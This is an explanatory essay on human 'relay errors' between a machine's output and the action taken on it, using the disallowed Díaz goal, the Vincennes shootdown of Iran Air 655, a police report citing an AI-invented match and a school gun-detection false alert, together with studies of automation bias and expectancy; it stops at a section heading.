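# When humans misreport what an AI or sensor displayed

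## From machine output to human report to action

Many machines produce measurements, detections or recommendations that people then act on. For example, a radar gives an aircraft's altitude, or a chatbot lists the illnesses that fit a set of symptoms. One person reads the result and reports it to another, who decides what to do. This usually works, but sometimes the machine's output is correct and the person reports something different, so the other person acts on a false report.

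The relay is the person who reads a machine's output and reports it to whoever acts on it. A relay error is any difference between what the machine displayed and what the relay reported, whether or not the relay notices it. The consequences can be terrible. In 1988, a US Navy cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after crew members reported that the climbing airliner was descending. A disallowed football goal from 2023 mattered far less, but the mechanism is easier to see there because both the picture on the screen and the words spoken over it are public.

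### The links in the chain

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how airline crews keep track of their speeds during a landing. Psychologists usually ask how one mind represents information and how those representations change as they move through it. Hutchins asked the same questions about a whole cockpit, including both pilots and instruments. We can apply this approach to any reading that passes from a machine through people by following the reading and checking at seven points whether its content has changed.

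1. The output is what the sensor or AI system produced. It can simply be wrong.
2. The display is what one person's screen or instrument showed at a given moment. It is often less than the whole output, and it can leave out the part that matters, bury it or go out of date.
3. The reading is what the person took from the display. People misread digits and look at the wrong line. They can also read the right line correctly and take it as the answer to the wrong question.
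4. The report is what the person then said or wrote. Someone who has read a screen correctly can still say the wrong thing, or say so little that the listener has to supply the content.
5. The understanding is what the decision-maker took the report to mean.
6. The action can go wrong in its own right. It can also put an end to any chance of correcting an earlier mistake.
7. The record is what remains afterwards. If it holds the report but not the display, nobody can compare the two.

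Relay errors occur when a person misreads the display or misreports what they read. It is often guesswork to tell which happened, because people can hear the report but can't observe the reading.

### The Díaz goal

On 30 September 2023 Liverpool, down to ten men, were drawing 0–0 with Tottenham Hotspur when Luis Díaz ran on to a pass from Mohamed Salah and put the ball in the net. An assistant referee flagged for offside, judging that Díaz had been nearer the goal line than the second-last defender when Salah played the ball. The referee, Simon Hooper, disallowed the goal.

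Darren England was the video assistant referee, or VAR, an official who checks such decisions against broadcast footage in a room away from the stadium. Under the *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, the body that writes the laws of football, the referee always makes a decision first, and that decision stands unless the footage clearly shows an obvious error. The protocol also says that the VAR hears everything the officials on the pitch say, but they hear the VAR only when he presses a button.

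In the transcript published in the BBC's *Every word of the VAR audio*, England says he is checking a possible offside and asks the replay operator for the "kick point", the frame in which the ball leaves Salah's foot. He then asks for a line across the pitch at the left boot of a Tottenham defender, Cristian Romero. The output therefore depended partly on people, who chose the frame and the boot before the system drew the line. PGMOL, which runs English professional refereeing, reviewed both choices and found them correct, according to the Premier League's *PGMOL release VAR audio from Spurs v Liverpool*. The resulting still showed Díaz so far onside that nobody needed to draw a second line.

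England read the picture correctly but, as Sky Sports reported, mistakenly believed that the officials on the pitch had given the goal. The picture showed an onside player, which seemed to him to confirm their decision, so he told Hooper "Check complete, check complete." Hooper thanked him, praised the room for a good process and restarted the game with a free kick to Tottenham.

Under the protocol, "check complete" amounts to "your decision stands", so its meaning depends on what the decision was, and it gives no information about where Díaz was standing. England meant that the goal stood, but Hooper, who had just disallowed the goal, could only take it to mean that the offside stood. Howard Webb, who runs PGMOL, made much the same point on Sky Sports' *Match Officials* when he asked of the phrase, "what are you check completing?"

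The failure occurred in the report. This is arguable, because England's mistake began with what he had in mind and not with his choice of words, but he read the display correctly. According to the Premier League's own summary, he decided that Díaz was onside. The content changed between that judgement and the message that reached the referee. It also seems unfair to blame Hooper's understanding, because he took the words in the only sense that the rules and his own decision allowed.

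The replay operator noticed within seconds. He told the room that the decision on the field had been offside, asked England whether he was happy with the image, and added, "The image that we gave them is onside." England's first response was "What?", which fits the account that he had believed the goal stood. Oli Kohout, an operations manager in another room, sent word to delay the game. By then, Webb estimated, about 20 seconds had passed. The protocol forbids a review once play has restarted, except for mistaken identity and certain sending-off offences such as violent conduct, and England repeated that he could do nothing. Nobody told the officials on the pitch. According to Webb, Hooper learned of the relay error only after the match, which Liverpool lost 2–1.

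### Four other failures that look similar

Several different events look the same at the end of the chain, where someone acts on false information or against the machine's output. They differ in where the content changed and what the person relaying it knew.

| | Output | Display | Report | What the relay knew when reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay error | Right or wrong | Shows the output | Differs from the display | Usually unaware of any difference |
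| Wrong output | Wrong | Shows the output | Matches the display | Unaware of the fault |
| Display fault | Right | Hides or distorts the output | Matches the display | Unaware of the fault |
| Override | Right or wrong | Shows the output | States openly that the relay is not following it | Aware, and says so |
| Lie | Right or wrong | Shows the output | Differs from the display | Aware, and conceals it |

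In October 2025, West Midlands Police was advising a local safety group on whether supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. The force's written report cited a November 2023 match against West Ham as Maccabi's previous game in Britain, but that match never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, recounts in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary, that one interviewee traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. On that account, the police accurately reported a wrong output that they should have checked.

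Display faults are harder to identify. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, an AI system that scans school cameras for guns, raised a false alert about a student holding a bag of chips at Kenwood High School in Maryland. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. The principal reported it to the school's police officer anyway at 7:17. The first patrol arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and officers drew their guns on the student.

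The principal had not seen the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that a person who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert, and the principal had paused to enlarge the image. If the message was out of view, the principal's report matched what the screen showed at that moment and the fault lay in the display. It was a relay error if the message was in view and the principal missed it. The inspector found only that zooming could have this effect, so it remains unclear whether this was a display fault or a relay error.

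An override involves no misreporting. If England had told Hooper that the picture showed Díaz onside, and Hooper had stuck with the flag anyway, the decision would have been wrong, but everyone would have known what the picture showed and who had overruled it. A person can be good at interpreting a system's output and bad at overriding it, or the reverse. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the EU's AI Act on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interpret its output correctly and, in a separate clause, that they be able to disregard, override or reverse it. These duties do not bind anyone yet. Under amendments that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June, they apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

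A lie and a relay error can use exactly the same words. They differ in what the speaker knew, and outsiders seldom have direct evidence of that. Conspiracy theories circulated after the Tottenham match. The audio counts heavily against them, because the operator has to explain the problem to England, who swears when he understands it. Without the recording, the public would have had only PGMOL's word that this was an honest mistake.

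### Automation bias, the opposite failure

Research on people and machines has focused much more on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, than on relay errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two forms of automation bias: users act on incorrect advice from an automated system, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a measure of the first form from an earlier review, counting the cases in which a person abandons a correct judgement for the system's wrong one. In a damaging relay error, the person instead replaces the machine's correct output with a wrong version. Researchers call too little trust in a machine "disuse" or under-reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts with "misuse"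 or over-reliance. A relay error need not involve either. England relied completely on the picture and still sent the wrong message. The unchecked Copilot claim, however, fits automation bias well.

### Why nobody notices

Hooper had no reason to doubt what he heard. He could not see the still on England's screen or overhear the conversation around it. The message came in the usual words from the usual person, and it agreed with his own decision. The recipient of a false report like this can tell it from a true one only by checking the display, which the recipient usually cannot see. The Díaz error came to light quickly because a replay operator happened to be looking at the same picture as the person who relayed the result. When one person reads a screen alone, there may be nobody else to catch the mistake.

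Afterwards, people tend to blame the machine. PGMOL called the Díaz decision a human error from the start, yet the argument that followed was largely about whether VAR works. The BBC's *Liverpool v Spurs VAR* included one pundit who called VAR "a real problem" and another who defended its record. The name adds to the confusion, because in IFAB's protocol the VAR is a match official, while most supporters use the word for the whole system of cameras and lines. "VAR got it wrong" can therefore be true of the official even when the picture was correct.

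Similarly, the complaints that led to Maryland's investigation accused the schools of running an "ineffective and inefficient" AI. That was a fair criticism of the first alert, but the police came because of what happened after staff cancelled it, including the principal passing the alert on 11 minutes later.

Even in the West Midlands, where AI did invent a football match, it got more than its share of the blame. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* placed the error "behind" the decision to ban the visiting fans. But the safety group first decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before the police submitted the report containing the invented match, although Cooke thought the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind. He listed seven other inaccuracies in the report and traced none of them to AI. For instance, West Midlands Police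 wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river, but Dutch police told his inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in an Amsterdam canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

Cooke could not work out where all this had gone wrong. The West Midlands force had spoken to the Dutch commanders by video on 1 October, but nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after writing them up in an email. Those present gave differing accounts. By contrast, PGMOL had kept both the still and the sound from the Díaz check, and anyone could compare them three days after the match.

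## Iran Air Flight 655: what the ship recorded and what its crew reported

The officers who investigated the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 had much better evidence than Cooke, who had conflicting recollections of a meeting and no recording to check them against. USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot the airliner down on 3 July 1988, carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to tracking computers and missiles. Its tapes recorded the airliner's position, speed and altitude second by second, and many of the operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty took testimony from the crew, compared it with the tapes and sent his findings to two senior officers, who added comments. His findings and their comments make up the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

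The ship's tapes show that the airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it, but several of the crew reported, or later remembered, that it was descending.

### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, at 06:47 Greenwich time (10:17 in Iran), bound for Dubai with about 290 people aboard. Vincennes had already been firing for four minutes at small boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which had shot at its helicopter earlier that morning. Military aircraft also used the airfield, and the task force had told the ship that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. It had also warned of more attacks around the Fourth of July weekend. Flight 655 was a regular service but left 27 minutes late that day. It stayed within its 20-mile-wide airway and climbed normally towards its assigned altitude of 14,000 feet.

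The ship's radar picked up the airliner over the runway, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for any aircraft coming out of Iran. At 06:50 the crew heard over an internal voice circuit that it might be an F-14. A minute later the ship told the task force commander in Bahrain that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Operators broadcast warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, but nobody answered. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another gun to bear, which sent books and equipment falling around the people tracking the aircraft.

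Captain Will Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. At 06:54:05, when it was between 11 and 12 miles away, he turned the firing key. The first missile launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that.

The table compares the tape data in the U.S. Department of Defense timeline with what crew members said at the time or recalled afterwards.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude on tape (feet) | What the crew said or later recalled |
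|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Identification supervisor reports a possible F-14; he later recalled 9,000 feet |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Recorded radio warning gives 7,000 feet |
| 06:52 | 25 | 8,400 | Air tracker recalled 12,000 feet, then a descent |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Recorded radio warning gives 10,000 feet; missile supervisor recalled a descent |
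| 06:53 | 15 | About 11,000 | Tactical information coordinator recalled 11,000 feet; an air controller recalled 7,700 |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Radar controller recalled hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | Tactical information coordinator recalled 10,000 feet and falling; air tracker recalled 7,800 |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | Missile supervisor recalled 7,000 feet at 6 miles |
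| 06:55:14 | – | 8,300 | Wreckage falling |

The radio warnings survive on tape. Over about three minutes, the crew correctly told the aircraft that it was at 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet as it climbed.

The air tracker's testimony is especially odd because within about two weeks he misremembered warnings that, by his own account, he had spoken himself on the military frequency. He remembered the aircraft reaching 12,000 feet at 25 miles and then descending, but at roughly that distance the warning on his frequency correctly gave 9,000 feet. He also remembered giving speeds about 100 knots slower than those on the civil frequency, but the recorded warnings on the two frequencies give almost the same speeds.

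### Where the F-14 came from

The report of an F-14 came first, and the equipment helped cause it. Aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer an electronic challenge with a code. Flight 655 answered throughout in Mode III, which any aircraft can use, with the code 6760. But the identification supervisor, who challenged aircraft from a separate instrument, saw a reply in Mode II with the code 1100. Civil airliners do not normally use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100.

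The instrument accepted replies only from a certain band of distances, set by a range gate. The supervisor selected the airliner's symbol as it left the runway, which placed the gate over the airfield. The symbol then moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield because operators had to move it by hand and the supervisor didn't do so for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried radio signals much farther than usual. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the challenge, and that the supervisor had then attached its code to the airliner.

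This is closer to a display fault than to a relay error. The supervisor reported a code that his instrument showed, but the instrument did not make clear which aircraft had sent it. He contributed to the fault by not moving the gate, and he inferred the type of aircraft from the code, which the display did not show.

The ship's main computers never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. The tactical information coordinator was the petty officer who passed details of air contacts to the ship's commanders. After hearing the F-14 report, he challenged the aircraft again and got only Mode III. This did not prove it was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft also answered in Mode III and sometimes followed civil airways. But he went on treating the aircraft as an F-14 even though the Mode II reply, the one positive sign of a fighter, had not reappeared.

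The source of the first mention of an F-14 is uncertain. Several people believed they had heard it from the ship's signals intelligence room, whose staff denied saying it. Fogarty thought the alert probably had come from there. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and was the first to review the findings, held that the identification supervisor's announcement established the label, regardless of who spoke first.

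The large screens made matters worse. Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four of them, each 42 inches square, which showed every aircraft as a symbol with a course, a speed and a typed label. Once an operator had typed "F-14" beside the airliner, the display included the mistaken identity but not the airliner's real-time altitude, which was the best evidence against an attack.

Individual consoles showed altitude as a number on a small read-out. The inquiry's list of the read-out's contents includes altitude but not rate of climb. No display showed the word "descending", so an operator had to compare the current number with one he had seen earlier to tell whether an aircraft was going up or down.

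### How the report reached the captain

The tactical information coordinator spoke over Net 15, an internal circuit meant for the ship's senior decision-makers. So many others had joined it that the crew had trouble passing information over it. The anti-air commander, call sign "Golf Whiskey", was listening on the circuit while sitting beside Rogers and advising him on air threats. Rogers would act largely on what this officer told him.

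The ship also had its own anti-air coordinator, who should have checked what passed from the petty officers' consoles to the captain. But Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer into the Golf Whiskey seat, and the officer working as coordinator had not finished qualifying for the job. The tapes show that in the last minute before firing, he pressed "engage" several times when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, the tactical information coordinator saw him as weak and inexperienced and began to take the lead.

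Fogarty found that the altitudes passed over Net 15 were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that the aircraft was descending. He testified that he used "every open spot" on the circuit because he feared the commanders were forgetting the aircraft while they fought the boats. According to Crist, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, and he was shouting towards the end.

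Golf Whiskey had a read-out directly in front of him that would have shown the altitude rising, but Crist found that he made no attempt to check it. He told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft had left its flight path for an attack profile and was diving at the ship, although its recorded course had hardly changed. He later explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". These were people he had worked with and found reliable. He was also handling the radio to the task force, which Fogarty thought made it harder for him to assess the aircraft himself.

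Rogers, the third person in this chain, could not see the altitude because his screen and console were set to the boats. He did not usually use the read-out anyway, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. Golf Whiskey's mistake differed in kind from the petty officer's. He repeated the substance of a report he had heard, added a change of course, and passed it all on as if he had seen it.

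Some of the crew's readings were correct, and one led an officer to alert Rogers. At about 06:51 the officer watched the aircraft rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and Golf Whiskey. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label, and the inquiry recorded no follow-up. The officer had good evidence for his suggestion, but according to the record he told Rogers only that the aircraft might be commercial, not that it was climbing.

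USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, was also tracking the airliner. Its crew remembered some details badly. They gave several versions of the transponder code, and one man placed the aircraft at 10,000 feet soon after take-off while another recalled 3,500. But they correctly remembered that it was climbing. One saw it climb to 5,000 feet, a second read 7,000 and judged it to be the regular Iranian passenger flight, and a third watched it rise to 10,000 or 11,000. One crewman remembered that he and a colleague had told the ship's tactical action officer about the passenger flight, but the officer did not recall hearing it.

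The captain of Sides, David Carlson, saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the director of the Navy's history office, writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner but kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its superior radar, had better information. The inquiry, however, records that Carlson discounted the threat partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships, which suggests that he had not entirely ruled out an F-14. Sides had the correct altitude despite its less capable radar, but Rogers did not hear it.

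### Why anyone said "descending"

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second reviewer, called this "by far the most puzzling mistake". Part of the difficulty is that nobody taped the crew's conversation on Net 15, as Dotterway (1992) notes in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The evidence that someone said "descending" before Rogers fired is therefore testimony. There is a lot of it, including the tactical information coordinator's own, so he very probably did say it. But nobody can recover his exact words or exactly when he spoke.

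Fogarty asked for Navy medical experts to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing heavily on their advice, Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator, once convinced that he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". In the passages Crist quoted, the experts also mentioned fatigue and the tension of combat, and suggested that a person in this state may reject information that does not fit.

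The direction of the errors supports this explanation, because the crew remembered the aircraft as lower and faster than it was, which is how an attacker would look. The timing is harder to explain. The coordinator heard "F-14" at about 06:50, yet Fogarty found that the altitudes on Net 15 stayed correct for more than three minutes afterwards. The coordinator also correctly recalled 11,000 feet at 15 miles. If his belief changed what he saw or said, it did so only in the last half-minute. "Scenario fulfillment" may explain why he didn't question a descent, but it does not identify which number he got wrong.

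Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator might have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or might have mixed up the two numbers on his read-out. The inquiry gave this possibility one sentence, but the figures fit it well. When the aircraft was 12 miles away, its altitude was a little over 12,000 feet, so the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were about the same number. After that, the range fell while the altitude rose. Anyone who took miles for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate in Crist's account of the reports.

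The coordinator's own memory is also consistent with his having mistaken range for altitude. He recalled no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, followed by reports at every mile, and he remembered the missiles leaving when the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and 10 miles. It was actually at 12,950 feet. Confusion between the two numbers is the best explanation of what he said, although it can't be proved without a recording. It doesn't explain what everyone else reported. The air tracker remembered a descent between 25 and 20 miles, where the range was far too large a number to be mistaken for the altitude.

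**A reused track number.** Rogers favoured another explanation, that the crew had confused two aircraft. Each aircraft in the system had a four-digit track number, which ships shared over a data link so that they could all use the same number for it. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, but Sides had entered it as 4131. Vincennes's computers matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and freed 4474 for reuse. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

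Cox writes that Rogers asked for an update on track 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. He states as fact that this report correctly described a US Navy jet descending to a carrier. Dotterway reached a similar conclusion after statistically comparing the crew's recollections with the tapes and interviewing Rogers. She found that the data supported his argument about a second aircraft, and that stress had mattered less than the inquiry thought. Rogers told her that the track number was only part of the explanation. A later Naval Postgraduate School paper, catalogued as *The Vicennes incident*, treats the exchange of numbers as one possible explanation.

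The inquiry does not fully answer this argument. Fogarty found no track crossover because track number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, but the argument concerns 4474, which referred first to the airliner and then to the other aircraft. His own timeline also lends the argument some support. At 06:52 an operator aboard Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, while it referred to an aircraft flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The ship's later message gave the "F-14" a speed of 445 knots, but the airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit it.

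So somebody did look at the wrong aircraft, but it is much less likely that the tactical information coordinator's reports came from it. He was calling out ranges of around ten miles, and the read-out for 4474 would have shown about 110. He also remembered the track number changing to 4131 while the aircraft was more than 30 miles away. 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it. That was at 06:53:45 at the latest, about when the false reports on Net 15 began. The inquiry's timeline contains no question from Rogers about 4474.

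The theory may better explain the report of the air tracker, who announced a descent on another circuit, Net 12, without giving a track number. He remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles, which is close to the other aircraft's altitude at about that time. But the tapes do not show that he was looking at that track, and the airliner passed 12,000 feet about a minute later.

**Memory formed afterwards.** The identification supervisor, the air tracker, an air controller and the man handling the civil distress frequency all recalled the figure of 7,800 feet in their testimony. Another crew member remembered hearing it after the shot. The air tracker said of the figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind".

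The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, by Fogarty's reckoning 33 seconds after the first missile hit. He used this to explain one air controller's memory of 7,800 feet at 6 miles, but it could explain the other men's memories equally well. They may have seen or heard a real altitude and later remembered it as coming before the shot. This also weakens Dotterway's statistical evidence for a second aircraft, because her test depended on recollections that may already have been altered by what the men saw or heard during the fall.

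A late memory cannot explain why Rogers and Golf Whiskey believed, before they fired, that the aircraft was descending, unless they also had the order of events wrong. But it does make the many reports of 7,800 feet poor evidence of what anyone saw at 06:54. Crowe also doubted that the three other watchstanders who supported the tactical information coordinator had reached their conclusion independently.

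The four explanations cover different parts of the evidence. A mix-up of range and altitude fits what the coordinator said, and the F-14 label helps explain why nobody found that statement strange. The falling wreck accounts for the number that people remembered, and the reused track number is still the best available explanation for the 445-knot speed.

### How much it mattered

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computers had been his only source of information. But he found that Rogers had acted prudently given what his crew told him, and he recommended no discipline. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

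Crowe disagreed in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report. He accepted that nobody could be sure, but thought this one piece of information was unlikely to have settled the issue. The ship was already in a fight, and the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored every warning. At 13,000 feet and nine miles, it could still have attacked. Crowe also argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would still have had to treat it as a threat. Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many.

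Crowe's list fairly describes Rogers's position, but most of it was already true when the aircraft was 20 miles away. By then Rogers had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, and Golf Whiskey had asked to fire. He waited because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would have expected from a fighter. Two things changed before he turned the key. The aircraft got closer, which brought it within range to launch a missile of its own and nearer to the distance at which the ship's defences would become less effective. Rogers also heard that it was descending. The evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the shorter range from that of the reported descent.

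The report of a descent may have come too late to affect Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe put the coordinator's first mention of it 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The coordinator testified that he reported the descent when the aircraft was 11 miles away, possibly at 10, and at 9. On the tapes the aircraft was 12 miles away at 06:54:00 and 10 miles away at 06:54:19, so a report at 11 miles would have come a few seconds after Rogers turned the key. The ranges are rounded and the coordinator's memory was unreliable, so this is only weak evidence that the report came late. Crist and Fogarty both accepted that Rogers heard of a descent before he fired.

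Crowe was also asking what would have happened without the false report. Had the report been correct, Rogers would have heard in the same half-minute that the aircraft was passing 12,000 feet and still climbing. Elsewhere in his findings, Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. After "possible COMAIR", a report of a steady climb would have given Rogers a reason to hesitate, though he had only seconds left.

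### From the ship to Washington

The mistaken account went up the chain of command before anyone knew what the ship had hit. At 07:19 Vincennes reported by radio that it had shot down an F-14. Eight minutes later the task force sent a message confirming the kill, with details of altitude, speed and transponder code. By 14:45 the task force's staff knew that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai, and they now called the target a "probable" F-14.

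The ship's own formal message followed at 16:30, nine and a half hours after the shooting, and gave exact figures based on recollections from a noisy room. It still identified the aircraft as an F-14 using the military code 1100, and put it at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. It gave the course as 185 degrees instead of the figure of about 210 on the tapes, and the civil code as 6675 instead of 6760. Fogarty attributed the wrong civil code to the imperfect memories of the operators and the person who wrote the report. The task force commander forwarded the message.

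The ship's data contradicted those figures, but the tapes had not yet reached the analysts. A courier took them from Vincennes on 5 July, and the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, sent its first results on 8 July. Crist later noted the "direct contradiction" between the tapes and the ship's report.

The first public account misstated the ship's location. According to Cox, Crowe told a press conference shortly after the shooting that Vincennes had been in international waters. It had actually crossed into Iranian waters while pursuing the boats. Fogarty recorded this in his findings, but the version first released to the public left it out. Crowe later admitted the error.

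## How expectation changes a single reading

The investigators of Flight 655 suggested that a petty officer who expected an attack had unknowingly reported the plane's climb as a descent. Psychologists call this expectancy bias, the tendency to perceive, remember or record what one already expected. It can act at three points between a correct display and a wrong report. The person relaying the reading may misread the screen, read it correctly but misremember it a few seconds later, or remember it correctly but write down a different number. Few experiments have separated these three errors.

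A relay can also get all three steps right and still mislead the listener, by reporting a conclusion when the listener wanted the reading.

### Readings and beliefs

Suppose a radar operator is 95% sure that an aircraft is descending, which in odds is 19 to 1. The operator glances at a display and sees "ascending". The operator trusts such a glance at 9 to 1, meaning that "ascending" is nine times as likely to appear when the aircraft is really ascending as when it is descending. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, the operator multiplies the two sets of odds:

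Odds of descent = 19/1 × 1/9 = 19/9, or about 2.1 to 1

Probability of descent = 19 / (19 + 9) = about 68%

The glance lowered the operator's confidence that the aircraft was descending from 95% to 68%, so descent is still more likely than not. If someone asks what the aircraft is doing, an honest operator will answer "descending", although the display showed the opposite. The operator saw the display correctly, remembered it and reasoned well, but the answer is still a relay error if the listener takes it as a report of what the display showed.

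Operators presumably don't do this calculation in their heads. But even a perfect reasoner would send the wrong message in this example, so telling people to be less biased would not prevent the error.

Whether the operator's habit does harm depends on whether the expectation is well founded. Suppose the operator feels 95% sure on 1,000 occasions that an aircraft is descending, and suppose first that this confidence is justified, so 950 of the aircraft really are descending. A display that is wrong one time in ten will show "ascending" for 95 of those 950, and for 45 of the 50 that are ascending. An operator who says "descending" every time will correct 95 wrong readings and misreport 45 correct ones, a net gain of 50 accurate reports.

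Now suppose the operator's confidence is undeserved and only half the aircraft are descending. The display will show "ascending" correctly 450 times and wrongly 50 times, so the same habit will turn 450 correct readings into false reports while correcting 50 wrong ones. The operator feels equally sure whether or not the confidence is deserved. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack partly because of a transponder code that had probably come from another aircraft.

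The 9 to 1 figure covers both the chance of misreading the screen and the chance that the instrument is wrong, so it suits a hurried glance better than a careful look. If the operator could trust the reading at 999 to 1, the probability of descent would fall below 2%. A clear look at a reliable instrument should therefore overturn even a strong expectation. If it doesn't, the operator either distrusts the instrument too much or has hardly looked at it.

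The damage is greater when the listener shares the operator's expectation. Suppose the listener is also 95% sure of a descent, or 19 to 1, and also trusts the display at 9 to 1. Hearing the actual reading would lower the listener's confidence to 68%. But if the operator says "descending", the listener mistakes the operator's expectation for new evidence from the radar, multiplies 19 by 9, and arrives at 171 to 1, or more than 99%.

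An operator can avoid this problem by saying, "It shows ascending, but I think it's coming down." This takes a second longer to say, but the listener gets both the reading and the operator's opinion of it, and can weigh them separately.

### Looking without taking in

To show that someone misperceived a display, an experimenter needs a record of what it showed and the person's account of what they saw. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had both. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the cause. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its value for ten seconds. The computer logged every click.

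At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as each student accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which values the student had checked and what those values had been.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the meter had shown a much lower value. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

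Manzey and his colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students looked at the right meter, and it was correct, but they came away with the value they had reason to expect. If one of the three had reported the nitrogen flow to an engineer, the engineer would have received the wrong value. The expectation came from a machine, so this is also a case of automation bias, but a colleague's confident remark could presumably create the same expectation.

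Three people are very few. The questions also came just after the decision, so a student might have noticed the low flow and forgotten it within seconds, which means the experiment can't fully separate perception from memory. It does show that a person can open the right reading and still falsely report what they expected to see.

### Remembering a cue that never appeared

Memory plays the larger part in a 1998 flight-simulator study, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. They tested whether pilots used to electronic cockpits would rely on automated messages instead of checking their instruments. In one event, the pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. A real fire would have produced other signs too, but none appeared.

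Pilots shut the engine down anyway. Mosier and colleagues found that about two-thirds of those who did "remembered", when they later explained the decision, at least one cue that they would have expected to see but that the simulator had not shown. This became known as phantom memory.

A phantom memory goes further than a misread number, because there was nothing on the display to misread. A pilot with such a memory who told an investigator that a fire light had come on would be sincerely describing, in detail, something the display never showed. The false cues also all supported the shutdown. Ordinary forgetting would have removed or blurred real cues, but it would not have added false ones.

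It is less clear when these memories formed. Someone who has just shut down a healthy engine has a strong motive to remember good reasons for doing so, and the pilots described their reasons only afterwards. The phantom cues may therefore have arisen after the decision and played no part in it. The same doubt applies to the Vincennes crew's memories of 7,800 feet. Either way, the study is a good reason to distrust what people remember of a display when no recording exists, even if several details in their account fit together.

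### How often people record what they expect

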